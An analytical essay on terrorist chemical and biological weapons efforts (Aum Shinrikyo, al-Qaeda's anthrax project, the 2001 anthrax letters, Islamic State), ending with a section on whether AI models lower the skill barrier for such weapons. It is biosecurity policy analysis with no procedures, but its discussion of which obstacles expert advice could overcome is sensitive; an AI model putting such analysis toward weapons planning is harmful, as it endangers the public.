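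Some Aum members also felt moral apprehension, the barrier that former white supremacists in the United States mentioned most often, but the group had ways of weakening it. Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the Sakamoto murders. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where a video of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that he came out trusting Asahara and that none of the later violence troubled him. Another member testified that Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed someone else would object if the act was wrong.

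In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, including Asahara, and spent about $7 million. All lost, and Asahara received 1,783 of some 500,000 votes in his district. One of Sakamoto's killers ran off with $1.5 million and later negotiated for a share of it in return for his silence. Many of the renunciates who went out to campaign saw ordinary life again and did not come back.

Asahara had decided before the election that a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. Bleek treats the election as the trigger for Aum's turn to mass killing, but it was probably not the only cause. Aum had murdered four people before the election, and Nakagawa remembers hearing others discuss botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison, while they planned Sakamoto's murder. The defeat seems to have led Aum to turn its existing interest in poisons against the general public.

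Aum kept growing, and by 1995 it had around 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in Russia, Germany and the United States. A teaching page from the University of Pittsburgh puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and its net worth at about $1.5 billion. That net worth is hard to reconcile with the group's finances in 1990, which a $7 million campaign seriously threatened. Either Aum became much richer in five years or the estimate is too high, but nobody disputes that it could spend millions of dollars on weapons.

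### Five years of attacks

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1990 | Attempts to spread botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo | Nobody harmed |
| Autumn 1990 | Police arrest three leaders for land fraud | Aum dismantles its weapons facilities |
| 1993 | Attempts to spread anthrax in Tokyo | No known human casualties |
| November and December 1993 | Two sarin attacks on a rival religious leader | Target unharmed |
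| 27 June 1994 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | Seven dead, and an eighth in 2008 |
| July to December 1994 | Accident at the sarin factory, then closure | Factory never produces sarin |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | 12 to 14 dead |

After the election, Asahara ordered four lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed what they had made from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival sect. Asahara had told his followers they could escape the coming disaster by attending a seminar on a distant island. The disaster did not happen, but about 1,000 people came to the seminar and many of them became renunciates. The police and the public noticed nothing, so the failed attack did Aum very little harm.

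Nakagawa later wrote that Aum sprayed 20 to 40 times in 1990, and that this could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or, because the liquid was not toxic, as no attack at all. Anyone compiling a database of biological attacks has to choose one of these counts, and the choice can make bioterrorism look common or almost unknown.

In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons facility on the site. Aum assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled everything. In October 1992, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, members travelled to Congo hoping to acquire the Ebola virus. Aum then turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it released material from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell.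 Police visited and collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Aum worked on chemical weapons alongside its biological programme, and the chemical work eventually replaced it. Nakagawa lists 12 chemical attacks between November 1993 and May 1995, most of them attempts to kill a particular person, such as a lawyer or a journalist who had criticised the group. The first target was the leader of Soka Gakkai, a much larger religious movement. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, dates an attempt on him to March 1994 and reports that the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers, while Nakagawa puts two attempts in late 1993. Bleek writes that the targeted assassinations consistently failed, but one victim, Tadahito Hamaguchi, died in December 1994.

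Aum's targets in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, were judges in a court case involving the group. The judges survived, but people who lived nearby died. By then about 100 members were building and running a factory meant to make sarin on an industrial scale. It had a serious accident on 9 July 1994, less than two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, and shut in December. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues concluded that the factory had made no sarin and that all the sarin Aum used had come from a laboratory. The first edition of their interview study had reported that the factory made a little.

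Fearing discovery, the leaders also destroyed their stock of purer sarin a few months before the subway attack. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly prepared an attack with less pure sarin and released it on trains during the morning rush hour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths, a figure from the US State Department. Danzig and Zanders both give 13, and some later counts give 14. Estimates of the injured range from about 1,000 to more than 5,500, and about 6,000 people sought medical care. The larger numbers probably include many people who had little or no exposure but went to hospital as a precaution.

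Police raided Aum's compounds within days. That spring, members who were still free attempted another chemical attack, this time in an underground shopping area. Police arrested Asahara in May 1995, and Japan executed him in July 2018.

### Rank, secrecy and haste

The scientists mentioned in accounts of Aum were usually clever graduates with very little experience. Six men led the scientific work, and they had trained in physics, telecommunications, agricultural engineering, virology, medicine and chemistry. Five were under 30 when they joined. Nakagawa had spent about a year as a junior doctor, and the telecommunications engineer had left Japan's space agency after a month.

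Asahara filled posts from this circle according to trust and religious standing. Endo had studied viruses, but his programme worked with bacteria, and he put a physicist in charge of producing the toxin. Danzig and colleagues judge that Endo owed his position mainly to his religious progress and his talent for raising money. He had suggested that new members pay thousands of dollars to drink a little of Asahara's blood. His rank protected him, so he stayed in charge of the programme after each failure.

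Tsuchiya, by contrast, had a master's degree in chemistry, but the leaders regarded him as a quiet junior who supplied technical skill. In 1994 two colleagues backed a method he considered inferior for part of the work. He protested to Hideo Murai, the physicist who headed Aum's "ministry" of science, and was severely reprimanded. Tsuchiya said that the two men knew nothing about chemistry. This account is his own and favours him, and the study also lists him at the same religious grade as Endo, though he may have reached it only later. Still, Danzig and colleagues accept that Aum chose the weaker method because of who supported it.

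Aum was also bad at finding out whether its weapons worked. One member fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum toxin, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness. Nakagawa tested the product on mice and saw no poisoning, but some of the mice died anyway, which he thought left room for doubt. When attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. A laboratory in this position would normally ask an outsider, but Aum could not. According to Danzig's account in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, so Asahara, who decided how the money was spent, was probably among the worst informed about the results.

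Aum punished disobedience harshly, sometimes with torture, but rarely punished incompetence. Hiroyuki Kano, a member interviewed in a piece quoted by Unseen Japan, called the organisation "haphazard" and said that nobody was fired for a mistake. Shapiro described leaders who struggle to control members with different aims. Aum's problem was almost the reverse, since Asahara had extraordinary control over members and used it to enforce loyalty.

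Secrecy made these problems worse. About a dozen insiders did the research, supervised production and drove the trucks. Lower-ranking members who staffed the facilities often did not know what they were making, or believed that Aum needed it for defence, and even Nakagawa saw only parts of his colleagues' work. Errors could go unnoticed because so few people could recognise them. Aum also made many things it could have bought, usually with worse results, because it feared attracting attention, wanted to save money and believed in self-sufficiency.

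Asahara kept demanding quick results. He wanted two tonnes of sarin a day from a factory that had never produced any, and the rushed construction left it with dangerous leaks. He was also easily distracted. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, looked for uranium in Australia and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Bleek attributes the biological programme's revival in 1992 to Asahara's whims, because no outside event seems to explain it.

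Aum's leaders stopped work, at least for a while, when they feared the police, but never because of the accidents that repeatedly endangered their own members. They dismantled their facilities after the 1990 arrests, ended the anthrax releases after the neighbours complained, and disguised and then took apart the chemical factory in the months before the subway attack. The police were not close to uncovering a weapons programme in 1990 or 1993. They were remarkably passive towards Aum, even though one of its badges lay in Sakamoto's flat after his family disappeared. In both years the police seem to have disrupted the programmes by accident, because the leaders greatly overestimated what they knew. The leaders had better reason to expect a search in the months before the subway attack, since Aum was facing hostile press reports and court cases.

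Police pressure also had a downside, because the prospect of a raid prompted Aum to attack the subway. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack was far less destructive than one Aum could have prepared with more time.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that cults may be the groups least suited to developing such weapons, because a paranoid, fantasy-filled and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. That seems right about how Aum ran its weapons programmes, but the same atmosphere explains why Aum had them at all. Asahara could start a project with a single order, assign 100 people to it and pay for it through years of failure, and nobody could tell him it was a waste of money. Sceptical scientists might have managed the work far better, but they would be much less likely to start it.

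### Why the chemical programme went further

Training partly explains why Aum did better in chemistry than in biology. Tsuchiya was working in the field he had studied, while Endo was not, and Danzig thinks such training matters more in biology. When he presented the study, he said that an "appropriately trained" chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel. Written instructions helped Aum greatly in chemistry, but only because it had someone who could use them. Nakagawa later wrote that making sarin takes graduate-level knowledge and experience, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir*.

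Feedback was also faster in chemistry. The chemists could find out within about an hour whether they had made what they intended. The biologists never reliably knew what they had, and Danzig and colleagues could not establish it either, despite years of investigation and help from former members. Without clear results, a team can keep blaming its equipment instead of correcting its mistakes. Chemical supplies were also easier to obtain, and engineers who understand chemical plants are more common than those with equivalent biological knowledge.

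But the recipe was no longer enough once Aum tried to move from the laboratory to the factory, because nobody in the group had run a plant of that kind. Aum tried and failed to hire experienced engineers from Russia, which suggests that its leaders had recognised, rather late, that they lacked this experience. Both programmes also had difficulty spreading the product. Aum rarely killed its intended targets, and at Matsumoto it killed their neighbours instead.

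Aum is a weaker test than it first appears of whether chemical weapons are easier than biological ones, because the comparison depends on so few people. The group had one capable chemist, Tsuchiya, and no capable bacteriologist. If an experienced bacteriologist had joined and Tsuchiya had not, the two programmes might have ended up quite different. Danzig and colleagues do offer several reasons to think that chemical weapons are easier for any group, and most of these do not depend on who was in charge.

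One rule of thumb is that a maker of conventional bombs needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. Aum was much slower. Its biologists worked during parts of five years and produced nothing known to have harmed anyone. The rule presumably describes people who already know what they are doing, so it is little help in estimating how long a group like Aum would need.

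### Two readings of the case

Rosenau argues that Aum's failure suggests mass-casualty bioterrorism is far harder than many people had claimed. If a group with so much money, dedication and time could not do it, a poorer group should find it even harder. Bleek similarly concludes that if Aum's biological program had overcome its first obstacle, several others would probably have stopped it. Asahara himself decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

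The casualties also support this reading. Aum spent years and millions of dollars, and its two large sarin attacks killed about 20 people. Breivik, working alone, killed 77 with a bomb and guns. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), senior American figures responded to events in the 1990s by predicting a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared has followed. Known CBRN attacks from 1990 to 2024, including Aum's, killed 546 people in total.

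Danzig and Bleek put more weight on Aum's persistence. The group abandoned its weapons programmes several times but always came back to them, changing the agent, the equipment or the type of weapon. When one truck failed to spread sarin properly, members built a better one. Aum failed in a chemical assassination attempt in November 1993, killed seven people in Matsumoto about seven months later, and attacked the subway nine months after that. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be a warning of a more successful one, and that a firm response to a group's early crimes might prevent later ones. Danzig compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but the player eventually reaches a loaded one.

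These two readings are not independent, since Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research. They are also mostly about chemistry. The biological programme shows much less sign of learning. Aum began producing anthrax in bulk before it had any evidence that the material was dangerous, as it had with the toxin. Persistence helped when failures were informative, but Endo's team seems to have persisted without finding out what was wrong.

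How close Aum came to something far worse is a matter of judgement. Danzig and colleagues think that the subway attack would have been deadlier if the leaders had kept their purer sarin or had spread what they had more effectively, but they don't estimate by how much. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He knew the programme well, but the factory had already closed after its accident, and his forecast assumes that the police would have kept leaving Aum alone, which was becoming unlikely by the end of 1994. The purer sarin that was destroyed is better evidence of a near miss than his forecast, because Aum had already made it.

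It is also hard to know how often persistence leads to success. Aum is famous because it kept going until it succeeded. R.I.S.E. failed at once and disappeared, and other groups that failed quietly may have left no record. If most of them gave up, a failed attack is not usually followed by a successful one, and Aum is an exception. A government might still reasonably treat every such failure as a warning, because missing another Aum would be much worse than investigating a small sect unnecessarily.

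Aum's biological work is the better evidence that such weapons are hard to make, and its chemical work is the better evidence that persistence can succeed. The group came nowhere near a biological catastrophe, but it showed that an amateurish group can make a nerve agent and kill people with it if it has one good chemist, plenty of money and several years without serious police attention. That lack of attention was peculiar to Japan in the early 1990s, when the police were wary of interfering with religious groups and worried little about terrorism. Danzig and colleagues think that a group would now find it harder to build a factory the size of Aum's unnoticed.

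### Which failures an expert adviser could have addressed

The table sorts Aum's main failures by whether a patient expert in any relevant field could have addressed them, had the group been able to consult one at any time and in complete secrecy. The sorting is a judgement and concerns only the kind of problem involved.

| Failure | Mainly a problem of | Could an adviser have addressed it? |
|---|---|---|
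| Staff working outside their training | Knowledge and practice | Partly |
| No reliable way to judge results | Knowledge and honesty | Partly |
| Moving from laboratory to factory | Knowledge, practice and haste | Partly |
| Spreading the agent | Knowledge and practice | Partly |
| No access to outside opinions | Secrecy | Largely |
| Posts and decisions based on rank | Leadership | Hardly |
| Impossible deadlines and targets | Leadership | Hardly |
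| Money and time spent on fantasies | Judgement | Hardly |
| Dismantling facilities in fear of a raid | Judgement | Hardly |

Advice could have helped only partly with the first four, because Aum's people would still have had to do the work themselves without the tacit knowledge it required. The leaders' habits would also have got in the way. For example, an expert might have recognised a failed product, but Endo had every reason to keep that opinion from Asahara. Advice would have helped most if it had gone straight to Asahara, but he would then have had to believe it over the word of a trusted disciple.

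The categories also affect one another. If the technical work had gone better, Asahara might have been less impatient and his deadlines less absurd. Bad leadership could also have ruined good advice, as Tsuchiya's experience suggests. In him, Aum already had an expert chemist who lived in its commune and was willing to work for nothing. When he told his superiors that they were making a mistake, they reprimanded him and went ahead.

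## Al-Qaeda's anthrax project and the 2001 anthrax letters

Aum's leaders had a capable chemist but overruled him. The leaders of al-Qaeda, the jihadist organisation behind the 9/11 attacks, spent more than two years looking for an expert who could make anthrax for them and did not find one. The search ended when the United States invaded Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001. Around the same time, somebody in America posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. If the FBI is right about who did it, he did not need to recruit an expert, set up a new laboratory or find an accomplice.

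### The search for a specialist

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. His deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon, took charge of the biological work. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* (2009), by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes Zawahiri's April 1999 message to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Zawahiri wrote that they had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy" kept saying how simple the weapons were to produce. He had been reading about the subject and thought that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The two men started the project the next month with $2,000 to $4,000, a tiny fraction of what Aum had spent.

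Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Asahara had dismissed American warnings of this kind as a trick, but Zawahiri believed them, including the claim that such an attack would be easy.

In 1999 al-Qaeda recruited Rauf Ahmad, a microbiologist with a doctorate who worked for a Pakistani government research council. He travelled to Europe, gathered information from scientific meetings and visited a laboratory. In letters to Zawahiri, which American forces later found in Afghanistan, he reported little success and asked for more money. He had not obtained the most important things he had sought, and he apparently did not intend to do any of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri was unhappy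 with his results and his attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

Al-Qaeda then turned to its allies in Southeast Asia. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 9/11 attacks, asked the Indonesian militant known as Hambali to find a replacement, and Hambali proposed Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Two of the future 9/11 hijackers had used Sufaat's flat in Kuala Lumpur, and he had taken part in the bombing of Indonesian churches on 24 December 2000. He had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat moved to Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, and worked in a laboratory at a hospital there. (Accounts differ on whether he took over from Ahmad or had been working separately since 1999, with neither man aware of the other.)

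The invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Sufaat went to Pakistan and then Indonesia, where a relative of Hambali's who worked at a microbiology institute refused to help him start again. That December, Malaysian police arrested Sufaat and Pakistani intelligence arrested Ahmad. Pakistan released Ahmad in 2003 for lack of evidence.

### Qualified, willing and trusted

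Al-Qaeda needed someone with the right training who would do the work and keep it secret. Everyone it approached, or who approached it, failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Candidate | Qualified? | Willing? | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauf Ahmad | Yes | To travel and buy things, but apparently not to do laboratory work | Not for long |
| Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists | In the wrong field | Yes | Enough to advise Zawahiri |
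| Yazid Sufaat | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Hambali's relative | Probably | No | Enough for Sufaat to ask him |

The nuclear scientists had offered their services on their own initiative. According to Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, their advice did not help the biological work, as far as anyone knows.

These requirements conflict. A group learns to trust people by working with them for years, and someone who has spent those years in a militant movement has usually not spent them in a laboratory. Recruiting outside the movement gives the group more candidates, but it means telling strangers about the plan, which led police to arrest the founders of R.I.S.E.

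Al-Qaeda's leaders also had trouble judging the specialists they did find. When Ahmad came back with nothing, Zawahiri had to decide whether the task was hard or Ahmad was not trying, a problem Shapiro describes in terrorist groups generally. Zawahiri had medical training but no experience of this kind of work. He seems to have blamed Ahmad at least in part, and he then gave the job to someone more loyal but less qualified.

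Pita and Gunaratna conclude that failed attempts to recruit scientists characterised the project. They add that even one good recruit would not have been enough, because the work needs a team with several kinds of expertise, and state programmes with such teams still ran into serious trouble. They think a small independent cell would be much less likely to assemble such a team. Some of their evidence, including Ahmad's dismissal and the refusal in Indonesia, comes from their interviews with members of the intelligence services that arrested and questioned the men, so outsiders cannot check it.

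An Iraqi insurgent network had the same problem as al-Qaeda. Leitenberg writes that the network sought chemical weapons after the 2003 invasion and had sympathetic businessmen to supply it. It recruited an older chemist and then a younger one, but neither could make what it asked for. The American-led Iraq Survey Group had broken up the network by June 2004.

### How close al-Qaeda came

The lowest estimate of the programme's progress comes from American and Malaysian security officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. They said it was in its early "conceptual stages" when the invasion cut it short (Sullivan, 2004). But the same article attributes that phrase to Sufaat, who used it in custody, so the officials may simply have been repeating him. He had good reason to play down what he had done, and one official called him evasive on this subject. The Pentagon had also said in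 2002 that US forces found traces of anthrax at a suspected weapons site in Kandahar. This suggests the work may have gone beyond the conceptual stage, although the traces could have come from the surroundings.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort after 9/11 to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, took the project much more seriously. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) calls it another plot on the scale of 9/11, run personally by Zawahiri and intended to cause mass casualties in the United States. He thinks the leaders saw anthrax as a way to get the effect of a nuclear bomb if they could not obtain one. He points to the seniority of the people in charge, the strict secrecy and the leaders' apparent lack of interest in crude poisons. This is fairly good evidence of ambition but little evidence of ability, and Mowatt-Larssen himself writes that al-Qaeda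 probably learned how difficult such weapons are.

George Tenet, the CIA's director in 2001, made the most specific claim of progress. In the memoir passage reproduced in Scoop's *Excerpt*, he writes that Sufaat spent a week that summer briefing Zawahiri and Hambali on his progress in isolating anthrax, and that Sufaat had completed this phase. Tenet and Mowatt-Larssen were colleagues at the CIA, so their accounts are not independent. Some of what the agency knew came from prisoners, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom it tortured and who later retracted some of what he had said about anthrax.

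The highest and lowest estimates therefore both depend heavily on what Sufaat said about himself. He had a motive to exaggerate in Kandahar, where he reported to the men who had dismissed his predecessor for poor results. Zawahiri, like Asahara, was poorly placed to catch an exaggeration. Later, in a Malaysian prison, Sufaat had a motive to minimise his work because he was talking to people who could keep him there.

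Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmad and Sufaat set up a laboratory and obtained anthrax, and that their efforts were "disrupted only by the US invasion". Her source is a 2010 news report that also quotes Mowatt-Larssen, so her account adds little independent support. She later says the project had not produced a usable weapon before the invasion, and compares al-Qaeda's lack of capability with Aum's. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement that a lack of technical capability does not explain why al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack on the United States.

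Leitenberg is the most skeptical. He calls the project "mildly serious" but badly run, and says that Sufaat was unqualified and achieved nothing. He relies on declassified documents, which are better evidence than a prisoner's word. But the most informative ones, Ahmad's letters, date from 1999, before Sufaat had a laboratory. They show convincingly that Ahmad failed. Leitenberg's case about Sufaat rests on a thin CV and the absence of any sign that he succeeded, and a project that its leaders kept this secret might not have left many signs.

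Leitenberg and Harmouch disagree in the same way about a 2004 plot in Jordan. Harmouch says it nearly became a mass-casualty chemical attack involving 20 tons of industrial toxins. Leitenberg, who obtained a list of the chemicals from the Jordanian government, reports a very large quantity of explosives and a very small quantity of pesticide. Leitenberg's account is better sourced, which is a reason to be careful with Harmouch's other examples.

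An official American commission on intelligence reported in 2005 that the anthrax project was more advanced than analysts had believed before the war. Those analysts had known very little about the project, so almost any discovery would have put it ahead of their estimate. The commission also said that questions remained about how reliable its information was.

None of these sources shows that al-Qaeda had a usable weapon. They disagree mainly about how far it would have got with more time. If Sufaat started after the church bombings, he had about nine months before the invasion, and he spent some of that time travelling. If he had been working since early 1999, he had more than two years and still produced no weapon, which makes him look less capable. Aum's much larger and richer biological programme never succeeded, so Sufaat alone would probably have needed much longer, if he could have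 done it at all.

But more time would also have let Zawahiri find someone better. He replaced Ahmad instead of giving up, and Sufaat tried to start again within weeks of losing the laboratory. On this evidence, Harmouch is right that outside force ended the attempt, even if the shortage of qualified people is the main reason the project had made so little progress by then. The arrests also mattered because they removed the few people who knew the work.

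### Whether al-Qaeda would have used it

Al-Qaeda's leaders may also have been reluctant to use weapons of mass destruction. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, draws on a manuscript by a man said to have sat on al-Qaeda's ruling council. According to the manuscript, the leaders first wanted such weapons, above all nuclear ones, to deter the United States, and they disagreed about how an attack would look to sympathisers abroad and even to parts of al-Qaeda itself. Wesley believes that they planned to acquire the weapons before deciding what to do with them, and that their reservations faded as the biological work went on. A single manuscript of uncertain origin is weak evidence, but the concern it reportedly describes, about how sympathisers would react, also restrains other groups that could lose supporters.

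Al-Qaeda's leaders also seem to have been choosy about the scale of their attacks. According to Mowatt-Larssen, Zawahiri called off a poison gas attack on the New York subway in 2003 because he wanted "something better". Mowatt-Larssen infers that the leaders picked weapons for their effect on a target, regardless of how easy they were to get, and that after 9/11 they may have been unwilling to settle for a small attack. Many lone actors scale down their plans, but al-Qaeda's leaders apparently refused to, and on Mowatt-Larssen's account this may have prevented some attacks that the group could have managed.

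The anthrax project may have got nowhere for a simpler reason. Al-Qaeda wanted the most destructive attack it could manage, and hijacking airliners was a much better option than anthrax. While Ahmad was asking for his expenses, the same leaders were preparing the 9/11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people. They already had men who were willing to die, and those men could learn the necessary skills at ordinary flying schools.

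### The 2001 letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and the offices of two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators came to believe that the source was inside the US research establishment, though many Americans had at first suspected al-Qaeda.

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, a former Army scientist named Steven Hatfill. *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe* (Willman, 2008) reports that investigators focused on him too early and that the Justice Department eventually agreed to pay him $5.82 million to settle a lawsuit. *Scientist's Suicide Linked To Anthrax Inquiry* (Shane and Lichtblau, 2008) reports that agents pursued Hatfill for four years before they turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed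 himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

*Government Asserts Ivins Acted Alone* (Johnson, Wilber and Eggen, 2008), a Washington Post report, lists the evidence that officials then presented publicly: a near-perfect match between the mailed anthrax and spores in Ivins's custody, a record of late-night laboratory work just before the mailings, and emails with wording similar to that of the letters. According to the report, officials alleged that his motive came from his work on a controversial anthrax vaccine whose production had been suspended. An attack would presumably have made the vaccine look necessary again.

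Many of Ivins's colleagues did not believe he had sent the letters. Physics Today's *Scientists raise queries over FBI anthrax probe* (2008) reports that they argued he had neither a motive nor the means to make a powder of that quality, and that they remembered the FBI's earlier mistake. They were better placed to judge his technical ability than his motives, which he could have kept secret. Most of the case was also circumstantial. Emptywheel's *Bioterrorism on a Grassy Knoll* distinguishes the fairly strong evidence tying Ivins to the anthrax from the weak evidence that he mailed it. Other people had access to the same material, so tying him to it does not establish that he mailed it.

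The FBI closed the case in 2010, maintaining that Ivins had acted alone. In 2011, a National Academies committee that had reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request found it consistent with that conclusion, but said that science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Ivins remains the most likely culprit, but his guilt was never established in court.

If Ivins did send the letters, he faced almost none of the barriers that held up al-Qaeda. He had decades of training, and his employer supplied the laboratory and the bacteria. He didn't need to persuade or pay anyone, so no accomplice could inform on him. He could work at night without an elaborate cover story because the laboratory was his workplace. ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect* reports that he kept a clearance to handle deadly agents after becoming the leading suspect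 and lost it only in July 2008.

Nothing outside Ivins seems to have stopped him, so he probably chose to limit the harm. If he wanted to revive a vaccine, as alleged, he needed fear and publicity, not thousands of deaths. The sender also told the senators that the envelopes held anthrax, which gave exposed people a chance to get treatment and which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to do. The letters show that one skilled insider can carry out a deadly biological attack, but the alleged motive is quite different from Zawahiri's. People with the skill for such an attack seldom want to commit mass murder, and the sender may not have wanted to either.

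If Ivins was innocent, we can't draw a lesson about motive from the case, since nobody knows what the real sender wanted. Most of the lesson about skill and access still holds, because the quality of the material points to somebody with professional training. Leitenberg, who accepts that the culprit was a highly trained biodefence researcher, notes that few analysts include the case when they discuss terrorists. Leaving it out makes biological attacks look harder than they are for an insider. But treating the letters as a sign of what a group like al-Qaeda could do from a hospital in Kandahar would be just as misleading.

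### A group with territory

Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had advantages that al-Qaeda's project lacked, including a substantial income and control of Mosul, a large city with a university, where its people could work without fear of a police raid. It began using chlorine and industrial chemicals as weapons in 2014, and a year later it made mustard agent, a poison used in the First World War. Leitenberg believes it was the first group outside government to make a chemical warfare agent since Aum, more than 20 years earlier. He thinks reports of a large team of foreign experts are muddled or false, and that a single French recruit was apparently responsible for the work.

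Leitenberg describes the agent as poor in quality and its production as small and slow. Private monitors counted 76 alleged chemical attacks up to October 2017, fewer than two a month, and only 17 of these involved mustard agent. These totals may be much too high. International inspectors verified only a handful of the mustard attacks, and both main sources had reasons to inflate the numbers. Islamic State wanted to frighten its enemies, and the Syrian government blamed insurgents for its own use of chlorine. Reported casualties were very low. Islamic State had promised sustained chemical attacks in defence of Mosul but did not carry them out.

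In the master's thesis *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, Lucey (2021) compares Islamic State with Aum and concludes that a group is more likely to pursue chemical weapons if it has a safe haven or can change its technical approach. This is plausible, since both groups had room to work and switched methods when one gave poor results. But both also succeeded in making chemical weapons. Without a comparison to groups that failed, the thesis cannot show which of their shared features mattered, and al-Qaeda had a safe haven in Afghanistan too.

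Holding territory gave Islamic State time to work on chemical weapons and removed most of the need for secrecy, yet these weapons remained a minor part of its violence. One reason was the group's limited skill. It probably also preferred the guns, truck bombs and thousands of fighters it already had, which killed far more people for the same effort. Iraqi forces, with American air support, recaptured Mosul in July 2017, taking away territory that had made the work possible.

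## Technical skill as a barrier, and what AI does to it

Aum, al-Qaeda and Islamic State all had money and willing members but were short of people who could do the technical work. An AI model can now explain much of that work at any hour, if its developer allows it. How much this helps an attacker depends on how much of the skill can be put into words.

Guns, knives and vehicles take little skill to use, so technical skill is a barrier mainly for explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most research on AI assistance concerns biology.

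### Written knowledge and practice

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, formulas or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to describe it fully. A baker can write down how long to knead dough, but a beginner still has to learn by touch when it is ready.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a lack of information seldom held back past weapons programmes. One of her examples is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which a Russian institute designed. The institute sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years. The whole effort lasted five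 years, and the result differed from the original design.

She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their habits matter. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation's routines can also help its members learn or prevent them from learning. A weapons programme needs all of these at every stage, and the stages have to fit together. Secrecy makes this harder because people who must hide their work cannot easily discuss it, a problem Aum's scientists also had.

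Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, makes a similar case in her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* She interviewed scientists about experiments that had alarmed security officials and found that the work depended on practical skills that the published papers left out.

The Soviet example is good evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for professionals with state support. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a document, can try to answer questions. The visiting scientists presumably helped by answering questions and by showing people what to do. A model is much worse at the second, and nobody knows how much of the delay each kind of help would have removed. The Soviet factory also had to produce a weapon for war, while a small group might be satisfied with something far cruder.

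### The case that the barrier is weak

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They say that people can put most of what a technical project requires into words. Their first example is the Norwegian bomber Anders Breivik, who carried out difficult chemical work without a teacher. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a dangerous virus and judged their instructions and guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

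Breivik's bomb disproves the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, that nobody could do such work from written sources, but it doesn't show that many people could. Breivik was unusually disciplined, and even he had to scale down his plan. His project was also chemical, and Danzig's study of Aum suggests that biology depends more on practice than chemistry does.

In Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models, nobody had to carry out the instructions, which is the step that matters most to Ouagrham-Gormley. Brent and McKelvey could also tell whether an answer was right, which a novice often can't do. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even a flawless protocol is only explicit knowledge, so the reader still has to acquire the skill.

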